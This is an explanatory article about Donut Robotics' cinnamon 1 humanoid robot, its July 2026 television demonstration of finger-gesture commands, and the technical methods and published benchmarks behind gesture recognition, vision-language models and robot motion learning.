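# The cinnamon 1 humanoid robot and its claimed world-first gesture recognition

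## The July 2026 demonstration and the robot

cinnamon 1 is a humanoid robot from Donut Robotics, a startup with its head office in Tokyo. A humanoid robot is a machine with a roughly human body plan, in this case one that walks on two legs. The company wants it to take over work on construction sites and in factories, and says that people can command it with hand signals alone. In July 2026 viewers of a Japanese television programme saw a small sample of this: a person held up one finger and the robot waved, then a person held up two and the robot bowed.

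Donut Robotics calls the technology a world first. News On Japan's English-language article of 4 July, *Humanoid AI Robot Demonstrates World-First Gesture Technology*, states this as fact in its headline but attributes it to the developer in the text. The article also reports that the company had decided in advance which gesture would trigger the wave and which the bow. The software still had to tell one finger from two, but the robot did not work out for itself how to respond to each gesture. The company expects to tie the same kind of gesture to jobs on construction sites, such as pushing a cart.

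### In the studio

The company's representative, whom News On Japan names as Daisuke Goto, did most of the explaining in the studio. Donut Robotics names its founder and chief executive as Taisuke Ono, and its team page lists nobody called Goto. The most likely explanation is a mistake over Ono's name, since Taisuke and Daisuke differ by one consonant, but that doesn't explain the surname.

The robot walked in and bowed to the people present. Somebody then asked whether it knew a certain actor, and it replied aloud that it does not identify individual celebrities by appearance. Asked again, it said it could not currently recognise him by sight, but offered information about his works if someone supplied more details. The two replies suggest different reasons. The first sounds like a rule, such as developers of commercial image models often impose to protect privacy, while the second sounds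 like a missing ability. It is unclear from the exchange which reason applied.

Asked what it was good at, the robot listed conversation, explaining a situation while observing people's movements, and communicating through simple gestures and actions. It said it could help with greetings, directions and simple explanations, which is roughly a receptionist's job rather than construction work. The robot's description of itself is weak evidence of its abilities. In April, for example, cinnamon 1 told the audience at a Tokyo technology conference that it liked sushi and ramen, according to Tokyo Updates' *A Japanese Robotics Startup Looks Ahead to the Humanoid Age*.

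Somebody then asked the robot what kind of place it was in, a question whose answer people in the room could check. It described a studio, with filming equipment, cameras and lights in front of it and staff who seemed to be working nearby. Behind it, it said, four people sat at a bright, well-appointed table, like the set of a talk show. The company's representative explained that a camera at the back lets the robot see its surroundings through 360 degrees. To produce such descriptions, cinnamon 1 has a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Donut Robotics lists a VLM among the robot's features on its product page. Describing a scene is an ordinary task for a current VLM, and nothing in News On Japan's account suggests that the answer was scripted, although a company that knew the studio in advance could have scripted it.

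News On Japan also reported that the robot's head moved while people talked, "as if checking its surroundings". The robot may have been following voices or faces, or it may have been running a stock animation that made it look attentive. The two would look much the same to someone in the studio.

The robot then responded to finger gestures, which the programme treated as the main feature. It waved when shown one finger and bowed when shown two. It had already bowed earlier in the appearance, so the gesture only added a new way to trigger that movement. The company's representative argued that gestures are practical because speech is hard to hear on a construction site or at an airport, and because several people could direct one robot from different sides without microphones.

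The studio discussion then turned to Japan's position relative to the United States and China, and to jobs. The company's representative thought researchers and scholars would be among the easiest people to replace, because research already uses AI, and that AI could take over part of teachers' work. Doctors and politicians would be harder to replace, for ethical and legal reasons as much as technical ones, and work that depends on human contact and emotional presence would probably remain. Replacing a scholar would hardly require a robot body, so much of this forecast is about AI software in general and has little to do with cinnamon 1.

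### Recognising a gesture and obeying it

The robot's wave involved both gesture recognition and gesture control. Gesture recognition is software that identifies a hand or body movement from sensor data, usually camera images, and outputs a label such as "one finger". Gesture control is the use of recognised gestures as commands to a machine. *Robot Gesture Control*, D-Robotics' software documentation, treats the two as separate stages of one program. Developers are free to choose which command each gesture triggers. In the D-Robotics program, a thumb pointing left turns the robot left, but a victory sign has the less obvious effect of making it drive backward. Donut Robotics similarly chose two fingers as the command for a bow.

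The cart is a fair but slightly generous example. Changing the entry for one finger from "wave" to "push the cart" is a small edit, though nobody in the studio asked the robot to push anything. A wave works wherever the robot stands, but pushing a cart depends on where the cart is, what is on it and who is in the way, and the robot can't get any of that from the finger.

The distinction also affects what the company claims to have done first. News On Japan wrote of a world-first "gesture-recognition technology", but Donut Robotics makes a narrower claim. Its product page advertises the world's first "Silent Gesture Control", which it describes as controlling a humanoid robot with gestures. In a press release of 5 October 2026, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), the company again limits the claim to humanoids and says it has filed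 a patent application.

Donut Robotics had been promoting the feature for more than five months when television viewers saw it in July. Robotic Gizmos' *cinnamon 1 bipedal robot* reproduces a post from 21 January 2026, the day the robot launched, that singled out "Silent Gesture Control" as what set it apart.

Robotic Gizmos, a gadget site, also credits cinnamon 1 with its own vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is an AI model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, where a VLM would output only text. One example is Gemini Robotics 1.5, which is described in IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday* (2025) as turning what the robot sees and what someone has asked for into motor commands. Donut Robotics claims less for its own robot than the gadget site does. On its product page, the company lists the VLM as a feature of cinnamon 1 but says only that it has "begun work"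 on a VLA, and in the October release it calls such models an early-stage technology worldwide. The company's wording is safer to rely on here. The finger demonstration does not show whether cinnamon 1 has a VLA, because a robot could wave at one finger and bow at two using only a gesture recogniser and a list that matches each gesture to a movement.

The coverage also repeatedly uses the term "physical AI", which means AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. News On Japan describes it as AI placed inside a machine body, which is close but leaves out the acting. Tanabe (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Attracting Attention with Advances in Physical AI*, lists humanoid or general-purpose machines as one of four groups of applications, alongside mobility, industry, and services and life support. Tanabe emphasizes performing tasks flexibly while interacting directly with the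 surroundings. By that standard, the two preset gestures were a modest example of physical AI, and the description of the studio, though it looked unscripted, was not a physical task.

A footnote in *加速する中国のヒューマノイドロボット戦略*, an article on China's humanoid strategy (金, 2026), gives the usual reason for building a robot in human shape, which is that it can work in places designed for people without anyone having to adapt them. The footnote also counts wheeled robots as humanoids, so walking is not strictly part of the definition, although Donut Robotics emphasizes it. By the company's figures, cinnamon 1 is about 170 cm tall and weighs about 70 kg, about the size of the workers it is meant to relieve.

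### The company and its cinnamon robots

Donut Robotics began in 2014 in a garage in Kitakyushu, in Fukuoka Prefecture, south-western Japan. Ono, a self-taught product designer, had started a first business at 22 and, after several failures, appeared on television as a "design master". In the October release, Ono recalls wanting to build a small robot to watch over a mother who lived far away. Donut Robotics became a registered company on 4 January 2016. Its break came in 2017, when the Haneda Airport Robot Project, a trial scheme at one of Tokyo's two main airports, selected its proposal for a robot that would translate and give directions.

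For most of its history, the company made small machines for talking to people. The early cinnamon was a communication and monitoring robot, which Donut Robotics placed in airports and welfare facilities. MEDIROM, a Japanese healthcare company, signed a partnership to link it to a wrist tracker, so that its conversations with older people could draw on their vital signs. A later model, cinnamon guide, patrols shops to deter theft, serves customers and translates. Donut Robotics also drew attention abroad with a "smart mask" called C-FACE, showed its products at the CES electronics fair in 2022 and won an EY Innovative Startup award in 2024. None of this work required a robot to walk or handle heavy objects, but it fits what cinnamon 1 did best in the studio, which was to hold a conversation and describe a room.

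On an older company page, Donut Robotics called its planned two-legged humanoid for security and factory work "cinnamon Z" and promised an announcement in 2025. The company's 2026 line-up includes no robot of that name, and cinnamon 1 looks like the same plan, renamed and a little late. The company's July slides (Donut Robotics, 2026) date cinnamon 1's launch event to 21 January 2026.

The smaller cinnamon mini followed on 27 April at SusHi Tech Tokyo, the innovation conference where cinnamon 1 said it liked ramen. It is about 130 cm tall, weighs around 35 kg and is meant for shops, hotel receptions and stage shows. Two days later, four of them danced beside the pop group ATARASHII GAKKO!, using steps they had learned from videos supplied by the group. The announcement, PR Times' *Donuts Robotics Unveils New Physical AI at 'SusHi Tech Tokyo 2026'* (2026), presented learning from video as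 a replacement for motion capture, the usual method of recording a performer's movements with sensors or markers. By October, the company listed both video and motion-capture data as sources its robots learn from.

cinnamon 2 had a preview in August 2026 at a trade fair, AI Expo Summer, and the October release scheduled its official announcement for the autumn. After the fair it too appeared on a television news programme, where it danced and described the studio in words. That was a separate broadcast from the one in July, and a different robot. Nor is cinnamon 2 the same thing as "cinnamon 2.0", a two-armed household helper that Donut Robotics had earlier begun developing for chores such as folding laundry.

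Donut Robotics calls cinnamon 1 the first mass-produced bipedal humanoid from a Japanese brand. The word "brand" matters because Donut Robotics supplies the AI, but another manufacturer builds the body overseas.

Donut Robotics' construction-site ambitions can be traced to one of its shareholders, MBS, a listed company that renovates the exteriors of buildings. The two have a capital and business alliance to bring robots onto construction sites, and the founder of MBS became an adviser to Donut Robotics in 2025 with that aim. The cart in the studio discussion is part of this plan, as are the tasks on a roadmap in the July slides, which for construction include carrying reinforcing bars, setting steel frames and working an electric hammer. The company adapted the roadmap from a study for Japan's economy ministry. According to a note on the slide, the specific applications are what the company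 has in mind at present.

Donut Robotics says on its product page that it has already introduced cinnamon 1 to major companies, but it doesn't name them. Ono, the chief executive, told Tokyo Updates, a Tokyo city government site, that the first target is simple, repetitive factory tasks, with construction to follow later. Ono also writes on the company's website that "there is still little that humanoid robots can do." The best-documented trial is with nursing home residents. Charm Care, which operates more than 100 private nursing homes, has been running it since July 2026, the month of the broadcast, and has agreed to buy ¥300 million of new shares in Donut Robotics. According to the October release, the robot's patrol functions are finished, and the two companies are now starting on support for nurse calls. A resident would press a button and state a request, without using hand signals,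 and the robot would come to the bedside to help.

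## How the robot can read scenes and hand gestures

Donut Robotics does not appear to have published a technical account of how cinnamon 1 recognises gestures, or any accuracy figures. Its product page does not specify whether "Silent Gesture Control" depends on the robot's VLM. The company's patent application may describe the method, but patent offices normally keep applications confidential for 18 months. Humanoid.Guide's *Cinnamon 1*, a specification sheet on a site that compares humanoids, is labelled "Not verified" and lists neither the camera's resolution nor the delay between light reaching the lens and the robot moving.

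Developers have two standard ways to label a picture of a raised finger as "one finger". They can reduce the hand to a few points and measure those, or they can give the whole image to a VLM and ask it a question. Either method, or a mixture of the two, could have produced the wave and the bow that viewers saw in July. The steps below are standard practice, but Donut Robotics may do things differently.

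### From a camera image to a finger count

Hand landmarks are the estimated positions of the wrist, finger joints and fingertips in an image. MediaPipe Hands, a free Google program that many gesture systems build on, estimates 21 of them, one for the wrist and four for each digit. The landmarks don't record anything else in the picture, such as sleeves, skin colour or the studio set.

The program has to find the hand before it can place any points. MediaPipe searches for palms, which are easier to detect than whole hands because a palm keeps roughly the same shape whatever the fingers do. It then crops the image to the area around the hand, and a neural network trained on pictures with marked joints estimates the 21 positions inside the crop. In video, the program uses the landmarks from one frame to decide where to crop the next, and searches the whole image again only when it loses the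 hand.

The landmarks start out as pixel positions, so they shift when the person steps sideways and move closer together when the person moves away. Software can correct for both by measuring positions from the wrist and dividing them by the length of the hand. Suppose the hand is 200 pixels long, with the wrist at pixel (640, 500) and the tip of the index finger at (660, 310). The fingertip is 20 pixels to the right of the wrist and 190 pixels above it, because image software counts rows from the top. Dividing by 200 gives (0.10, 0.95). If the person steps back to twice the distance, the offsets shrink to 10 and 95 pixels and the hand to 100, so the result is the same. When some fingers are folded, the program can estimate the hand's length as twice the distance from the wrist to the middle knuckle.

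A simple way to count raised fingers is to treat a finger as up if its tip is farther from the wrist than its middle joint. By the Pythagorean theorem, the index fingertip is √(0.10² + 0.95²) = 0.96 from the wrist. The same calculation gives the other distances.

| Finger | Tip | Middle joint | Wrist to tip | Wrist to joint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | (0.10, 0.95) | (0.08, 0.65) | 0.96 | 0.65 | raised |
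| Middle | (0.02, 0.40) | (0.03, 0.68) | 0.40 | 0.68 | folded |

If the ring and little fingers are folded too, the count is one, and a robot with cinnamon 1's July settings would wave. If the person straightens the middle finger so that its tip moves to (0.03, 1.00), the count becomes two and the robot would bow. The thumb needs its own rule because it folds sideways across the palm instead of curling back towards the wrist.

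Tilting the hand left or right doesn't affect the result, since the distances stay the same. But the rule fails when a finger points at the camera. The tip of a straight index finger might then appear at (0.07, 0.56) and its middle joint at (0.08, 0.57), which gives distances of 0.56 and 0.58. The rule would count that finger as folded, so the robot would detect no extended fingers when someone points straight at it.

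Measuring the bend of the joint in three dimensions avoids this mistake if the software estimates depth well. *HandVQA* (Sayem, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses such a measure to generate questions about hands for AI models. It calculates the angle between the lines from a joint to its two neighbours on the same finger. It classes the joint as straight at 170 degrees or more, even if the finger points at the camera, and as completely bent below 105 degrees.

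Hand-written rules become awkward once the set of gestures includes a thumbs-up, a fist and an open palm. Developers then usually train a classifier, a network that takes the corrected landmarks and outputs a score for each gesture. The classifier can be small and fast because 21 landmarks with depth are only 63 numbers, compared with more than six million in a full-HD colour image.

It is also limited by those 63 numbers, which don't record where the hand is relative to the face. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) tested AI models on six gestures from HaGRID, a public collection of photographs of hand signals. Two of them are an extended index finger and an index finger held up in front of the lips. A finger counter would label both as "one", so the robot could respond with a wave when someone is asking colleagues for quiet.

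### Moving gestures and idle hands

A single video frame is enough to recognize a raised finger, but not a wave. A frame of a wave shows an open palm, which could also mean "stop". Beckoning someone closer and shooing them away also use similar hand shapes, and differ mainly in the direction the hand moves.

Developers separate such gestures by feeding the landmarks from successive frames into a sequence model, a network that takes the order of the frames into account. A common choice is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which updates an internal summary with each new frame, so its output depends on what came before. Many newer systems use a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which compares all the frames of a short clip with one another.

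Donut Robotics may now need something of this kind. *Japan Bets on Physical AI* (News On Japan, September 2026) reports that a peace sign or a bow can trigger movements in the newer cinnamon 2. The finger count above would handle a peace sign, because it is a still hand shape. A bow involves moving the upper body, so a landmark system would have to track the shoulders and hips, preferably over time, to distinguish bowing from bending to pick up a tool.

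Several frames can help even when the gesture is still. In *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on short videos of people pointing at objects. One model identified the object 66.1% of the time when given 32 frames spread evenly across each video, but only 61.3% of the time when given hand-picked frames that showed the pointing most clearly. On questions about the object's colour, shape or material, however, the hand-picked frames raised its accuracy from 51.3% to 61.0%. The surrounding frames seem to help a model work out where a hand is aimed, but to make it less accurate on questions about the object's appearance.

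A recogniser also needs a label for hands that aren't signalling anything. A classifier trained only on "one finger" and "two fingers" will assign one of those labels even to a hand holding a cup, because it has to divide its confidence between them. Developers therefore add a "no gesture" class and train it on hands that are resting, scratching, carrying or gripping. The choice of examples matters because photographs of empty hands in an office won't teach a classifier much about a hand gripping a drill.

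### False frames and the half-second wait

A recogniser that checks every frame has many chances to make a mistake. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If nobody makes a gesture in that hour and the software wrongly reports a gesture in 0.1% of the frames, it will make 108 false detections, or nearly two a minute.

The standard remedy is for the program to act only after several frames in a row carry the same label. With a requirement of 15 frames, the person waits half a second, and an isolated error can't trigger an action. If errors were independent of one another, the chance of 15 particular frames all being wrong would be 0.001¹⁵, or 10⁻⁴⁵.

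Real errors are not independent, because successive frames are nearly identical and whatever caused an error in one is usually still present in the next. If a worker rests a hand on a rail for two seconds with the index finger extended, the camera records 60 frames in a row that look like "one finger". No reasonable waiting period would remove that error. Preventing it requires a better "no gesture" class or some additional sign that the person is addressing the robot.

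Strict agreement also misses real commands. If a recogniser labels a genuine gesture correctly in 95% of frames and its errors are independent, it has only a 46% chance of getting the first 15 frames all right, so the person may have to hold the gesture for longer. Accepting 12 matching frames out of the last 15 raises that chance to more than 99% and still filters out isolated errors. Both percentages are rough because errors tend to cluster, but they show why developers often prefer a majority vote to requiring every frame to match.

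### Distance, gloves, poor light and hidden fingers

Hand gestures are harder to read from farther away because each finger covers fewer pixels. At two metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip four metres across, so a finger 1.8 cm thick spans about nine pixels. At ten metres the same finger spans fewer than two and begins to merge with the gap beside it. A robot that covers 360 degrees with only a few cameras needs wider lenses, which spread the same pixels over more of the room. Nobody outside the company can work out cinnamon 1's range without knowing the resolution and lens angle of its cameras.

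Thick work gloves make hand gestures harder to recognize because a landmark network trained mainly on bare hands relies partly on nails, creases and the outline of each finger. The glove covers the nails and creases and makes the outlines less distinct. In poor light, a camera has to keep its shutter open longer or amplify a weak signal, which causes motion blur or noise in the image.

Hidden fingers are harder to notice from the output, because MediaPipe places all 21 landmarks on any hand it detects. When one finger covers another, or a tool covers several, the network estimates the hidden positions from what hands usually look like. The skeleton can therefore look plausible but give the wrong finger count. Using more than one viewpoint would help, as would withholding a result when confidence is low.

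Developers still have to measure how much gloves, distance and light each reduce accuracy, because the main 2026 tests don't isolate these conditions. Kim and colleagues report scores by gesture and by scenario, and Choi and colleagues report them by type of question. One of the scenarios in *SafeGesture* is a construction site with a crane moving a load, but the site is described only in a sentence of text accompanying an ordinary photograph of a hand. Choi and colleagues filmed real scenes, but they shot 360 of their 400 real videos indoors. A score from either test would be a poor guide to how often cinnamon 1 would understand a gloved worker across a construction site at dusk.

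### How a vision-language model reads an image

A vision-language model doesn't need anyone to choose landmarks or define gestures in advance. It usually consists of an image encoder, a small network called a projector, and a language model. The encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers that represent their content. The projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses internally for words. The language model then processes the converted lists, called image tokens, together with the text of the question.

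It then produces the answer piece by piece. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

p(answer | image, question) = p(piece 1 | image, question) × p(piece 2 | image, question, piece 1) × …

Each piece of text thus depends on the picture, the question and the text so far. If a VLM is asked what kind of place it is in and has image tokens for lights, tripods and a table of guests, it will probably produce the word "studio", because those things and that word often occurred together in its training data. This process is enough to explain how cinnamon 1 described its surroundings in July.

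The same model can also identify gestures. A developer might send it a frame with the question "How many fingers is this person holding up? Answer one, two or none." An ordinary program then reads the answer and looks up the matching command. The developer can add a thumbs-up by changing the question, without retraining the model. The question can also cover details that landmarks leave out, such as a finger against the lips.

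Many VLMs lose fine detail because they shrink an image before encoding it, often to 448 pixels across. In the earlier example of a person two metres away, a hand nine centimetres wide would then span about ten pixels. If the encoder works in 14-by-14-pixel squares, the hand's whole width fits into one square. Landmark software avoids this by cropping to the hand first, and a developer can do the same for a VLM or feed it the image in several enlarged tiles. Kim and colleagues ran one of their models, InternVL2, on a single 448-pixel tile instead of the recommended set of tiles, and acknowledge that this may have lowered its gesture score.

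A second weakness comes from the language side of a VLM, which can fall back on whatever answer is likely in the setting when the hand is unclear. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 correctly described 19.8% of mimed actions in its own words when the background was blank, 51.2% when the background suited the action, and 12.8% when it clashed. The background changed the results even though a mimed golf swing, for example, is the same movement on a golf course and in a kitchen. Gemini 1.5 is an old model, but a developer would still want to test a newer one against misleading backgrounds before using it on a building site.

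### Speed and kinds of error

Landmark software is much faster. MediaPipe can process a frame in about 33 milliseconds on an ordinary phone, which is fast enough to keep up with a 30-frame-per-second camera. Smoothing over 15 frames then adds half a second.

VLMs took longer in tests. *Gestura* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interprets free-form gestures, which users make up instead of choosing from a fixed list. The system took 1.6 seconds to interpret a gesture on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. In a trial with a real device, the average response took 7.83 seconds, including communication and speech generation. An earlier system, GestureGPT, had taken 227 seconds. Choi and colleagues measured 2.58 seconds for a question about 32 frames with InternVL3-8B, an open model of modest size.

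A moving robot keeps travelling during these delays. Humanoid.Guide lists an unverified top speed of 3.5 km/h for cinnamon 1. At that speed the robot would cover about half a metre while smoothing software collected its 15 frames, and about a metre and a half during the 1.6 seconds that *Gestura* needed. A one-word question about a single frame would take less time than either VLM test, and processors keep improving. Even so, a developer would be unwise to route a "stop" signal through a VLM alone. News On Japan doesn't report the delay between the raised finger and the wave in July, so timing can't help identify which method the robot used.

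The two methods also fail in different ways. Landmark errors are mostly geometric, such as a misplaced joint, a finger seen end-on, or a hand shape the classifier has no label for. An engineer can usually see what went wrong by drawing the 21 points over the image. A VLM may produce a fluent but wrong sentence that gives little indication of why it is wrong.

Sayem and colleagues investigated whether such errors arise because the models misread hand anatomy. They generated more than 1.6 million multiple-choice questions from three sets of hand images with measured joint positions. Some questions, for example, were about whether a finger was bent at a certain joint or how far apart two joints were. Before extra training, open models from the LLaVA, DeepSeek and Qwen families often did no better than random guessing, especially on the spacing of joints. Some repeatedly gave the same answer,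 such as "close" for the spacing or "slightly bent" for the angle.

Training on these questions helped, and a model also gained 10.33 percentage points on a separate gesture-recognition task for which it had no specific training. Joint angles remained difficult even after the training. This matters less for cinnamon 1's two studio gestures than for a larger set of similar-looking signals, because a model can tell one finger from two without knowing the exact bend of each joint.

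### Describing people and identifying them

In July the robot described four people at a table behind it but could not say who a particular actor was. Describing a scene and identifying a person are different tasks. A model describes a scene by assigning its contents to general categories such as "person", "table" and "camera", which it can do even for people who are not in any database. To identify someone, a system has to match that person against a record.

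Face recognition, the most familiar method, starts by using a network to convert a photograph of each enrolled person's face into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same face give more similar lists than pictures of different faces. When a camera later captures a face, the system makes a new list, finds the closest stored one, and accepts the match if the two are similar enough. Requiring greater similarity reduces the number of strangers accepted but causes the system to reject more enrolled people.

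A VLM may be able to name a famous person without such a database, because its training data included captioned photographs of that person. This method is unreliable for celebrities and would not work for a newly hired scaffolder.

Donut Robotics seems to have added identification to gesture control by September. According to News On Japan, cinnamon 2 responds to gestures from registered users after confirming who is giving the command. The article does not specify whether the robot checks the face or something else. In a patrol function also described in the article, the robot photographs people and sends the pictures to a management department to report suspicious individuals. A camera and a VLM could photograph and describe an unknown visitor, but the robot would need a comparison with stored records to establish that the visitor is not a registered employee.

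Checking identity should stop the robot from obeying passers-by, but it adds another step that can fail. If the system accepts a registered worker 95% of the time and reads the gesture correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are unrelated, the worker's commands succeed about 90% of the time.

### Test results for gesture-reading models

*SafeGesture* comes closest to the task in the television studio. Kim and colleagues took 100 photographs of each of six gestures and paired every photograph with eight short descriptions of a setting, which gave 4,800 test items. They asked five VLMs to name the gesture and choose how a safety system should respond, from stopping at once to doing nothing. For instance, the correct response to an open palm was an immediate stop beside a crane but no action in a living room.

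| Model | Named the gesture correctly | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.2% | 46.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 50.5% | 32.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 45.8% | 32.9% |

The naming scores suggest that a good VLM can read clear, still gestures, and that the choice of model matters greatly. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other four are small open models, so current leading models may well do better. But every photograph in the test contained one of the six gestures, so the test didn't measure how often a model reports a gesture when there is none. A model could name all six perfectly and still mistake scratching an ear for one of them. The calculation of 108 false frames depends on this false-positive rate.

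The models score much lower on choosing a response, and misreading the photograph is not the main reason. When Kim and colleagues replaced the photograph with text giving the gesture's correct name and shape, GPT-4o's score rose only to 56.2%, and no other model did better. A table that gave each gesture its most common correct response would have scored 62.5%, though it has a slight advantage because it draws on the answer key. The researchers and their academic colleagues also settled the correct answers by discussion, without measuring how well people would do on the same questions. Still, the result is a good reason for a developer to use a VLM to name the gesture and a fixed list to choose the response.

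For a quarter of the items in *SafeGesture*, the correct response was to verify the situation or hand the decision to a person. GPT-4o chose this option 1,276 times, close to the 1,200 times it was the right one. Qwen2.5-VL chose it 16 times, and the other three models never did. A robot built on one of these last four models would need a separate check to make it wait when it is unsure, because the VLM would nearly always give a definite answer.

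VLMs have done worse with moving gestures. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer in which VLMs classified pedestrians' traffic gestures on video. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, compared with 0.70 for human experts. F1 combines missed gestures and false detections into one number, and a perfect score is 1. The experts also fell well short of that, so some of the gestures must have been ambiguous.

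Li and colleagues tried to improve on plain VLMs by adding MediaPipe's 21 landmarks to the video. They trained their system, *Gestura*, on more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs about what a gesture looked like, what it meant and what the person wanted. When the camera faced the person, as a robot's would, *Gestura* identified the intention behind 84.73% of gestures of familiar kinds and 64.14% of unfamiliar ones. When the camera showed the gesture from the person's own viewpoint, the scores were 66.14% and 21.71%. The researchers attribute the 21.71% score to having less training data from that angle.

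Their trial in a smart home was less convincing. It covered eight categories of intention, and the correct intention was among the system's five best guesses 69.23% of the time. If the system was choosing only among those eight, five different random guesses would have included the right one 62.5% of the time.

Pointing adds another difficulty because the model has to find the object as well as read the hand. Choi and colleagues asked 20 people to point at things around them while wearing smart glasses that recorded video. They then tested a range of models on 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 of the videos. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 62.6% correctly and Qwen3-VL-32B answered 67.5%, while guessing would have scored 26.2%. GPT-5 did better at naming the object (75.6%) than at questions about the order of several pointing gestures (53.6%). The camera was on the head of the person pointing,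 so a robot facing that person would have a different and possibly harder problem.

The researchers then gave some models explicit information about the hand. For each frame, their software estimates the 3D positions of 21 hand landmarks, and a small network compresses them into one extra token, which the VLM processes alongside the image tokens. With InternVL3-8B, accuracy at naming the object rose from 68.5% with ordinary training on the same data to 75.0% with the hand tokens. Drawing the landmarks on the video instead lowered accuracy to 57.1%, and writing out their coordinates as text made almost no difference.

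The system leaves out the hand token when it isn't confident enough that it has detected a hand. Choi and colleagues got their best results with a confidence threshold of 0.5. Accuracy on object naming was 66.7% at 0.1, presumably because false detections got through, and 64.9% at 0.7, presumably because the system discarded real hands. But accuracy was 68.4% at 0.9, which discarding real hands doesn't explain, so chance probably accounts for part of the pattern.

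The extra tokens lengthened the response from 2.58 to 2.84 seconds. If Donut Robotics already runs a VLM on its robot, as it says, adding landmarks would be an improvement that takes fairly little extra computation. It would also help on a site with several identical carts. *GesVLA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that robot models that rely mainly on written instructions have trouble when several similar objects are in view, and it feeds gesture information directly into a VLA for that reason.

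## How a recognised gesture sets off a movement

For the wave and the bow, the robot needs little more than a label such as "one finger" and a table of preset responses, which are movements its operators have assigned to particular gestures. Donut Robotics hasn't published its program, but a table like the one below is the simplest design that fits what viewers saw.

### The table behind the wave and the bow

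| Recognised gesture | Stored movement | Conditions for starting |
|---|---|---|
| One finger | Wave | Standing balanced, no other movement running, room beside the arm |
| Two fingers | Bow | Standing balanced on both feet, no other movement running, room in front |
| Anything else | None | None |

The program goes through the same steps each time a new label arrives:

1. If the label is "no gesture", mark the robot as ready for a command and wait for the next label.
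2. If the robot isn't marked as ready, ignore the label.
3. If the robot doesn't meet the conditions in that gesture's row, ignore the label.
4. Otherwise, start the movement and remove the "ready" mark.

The mark keeps one raised finger from setting off repeated waves, because the person has to lower the hand before the program accepts another command.

The balance condition matters because a robot that is still walking can't safely stop dead and bow. One way to check it is to calculate the capture point, the spot on the floor where the robot would have to place a foot to come to rest. In the usual simplified model,

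capture point = position of the centre of mass + speed ÷ √(g/h)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. For a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, walking at half a metre per second, the capture point is about 15 cm ahead of the centre of mass. The program can wait until that point lies within the area covered by the feet.

The demonstration is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the software could tell one finger from two. A robot that waved or bowed at random would respond correctly to both gestures one time in four. An operator with a remote control could also have produced this result, although nothing in News On Japan's account suggests this.

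Neither gesture tested whether the robot could decide what to do. A robot running this table would wave at one raised finger whether the person meant "hello", "wait a minute" or "one coffee". The presenter could have set a harder test by announcing a new rule aloud, such as "two fingers now means take a step back", and seeing whether the robot followed it.

### How a robot learns a movement

A stored movement can be as simple as a list of joint angles. The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that appears in much of the research described below, has 29 joints, so a three-second wave at 50 frames per second takes 4,350 numbers. An animator could enter the main poses by hand and let software fill in the frames between them.

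Replaying the list may be enough for a wave, since an arm is light compared with the rest of the body, but it is riskier for a bow. If the robot's upper body makes up 60% of its weight and has its centre of mass 35 cm above the hips, leaning forward by 30 degrees moves that centre 17.5 cm forward, and the centre of mass of the whole robot about 10 cm. If the toes are only 15 cm in front of the ankles, this uses up most of the robot's margin for balance and leaves little to absorb a push. People avoid this problem by moving their hips back as they bow, and a robot has to do something similar.

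Many developers now teach robots this kind of adjustment using recordings of people. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a large-scale system of this kind from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The researchers started with about 700 hours of motion capture, including walking, dancing, gestures and tool use. Software then fitted the recordings to the G1's joints, a step called retargeting, because a robot has different proportions from a person and can't bend in all the same ways. The researchers removed movements that the robot couldn't physically perform, such as sitting without a chair, which left 611 hours, or more than 100 million frames.

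The researchers then trained the robot in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method in which a neural network tries actions and is adjusted to score higher. The score rose when the simulated body matched the recorded movement and fell when it moved jerkily. The researchers also varied the physical conditions and shoved the simulated robot at random, so that the network would cope with differences between the simulation and a real floor. Training the largest version took about a week on 128 graphics processors.

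On the real robot, the network receives the desired movement along with recent readings from the joints and balance sensors. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simpler controller turns each target into a twisting force:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

With a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, a stationary joint that is 0.1 radians (about six degrees) from its target receives 10 newton-metres of torque. The targets needn't match the recording exactly, so if the robot starts to tip during a bow, the network can change the ankle and hip targets to keep it upright.

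SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements on the real robot, with one attempt at each. The standard for success was lenient, since Luo and colleagues counted a failure only when the pelvis, a hand or a foot was more than 25 cm too high or too low. But the average position error, measured relative to the robot's own body, was 2.6 cm. The feet were less accurate, at 5.4 cm, compared with 2.9 cm in simulation. An error of that size would hardly show in a wave, but it would matter more to a robot stepping over cables.

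### Learning from video

Donut Robotics says its robots can learn from ordinary videos of people, which are much easier to obtain than motion capture. Software must first estimate the person's pose in every frame. This is harder than reading a motion-capture suit because a single camera doesn't measure depth directly, and one limb often hides another. Small errors in the estimated pose can make the reconstructed feet slide or sink into the floor. Retargeting and practice in simulation can remove some of these errors, since a simulated robot can't put its foot through the ground.

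SONIC's results suggest the approach is sound. Luo and colleagues tested it in simulation on 68,326 movements from PHUMA, a public collection built largely from video, and it completed 97.2% of them. It also completed 98.5% of the unfamiliar kinds of movement in the researchers' own motion-capture data. SONIC can copy a person live through a single webcam, using software that estimates their pose at least 60 times a second.

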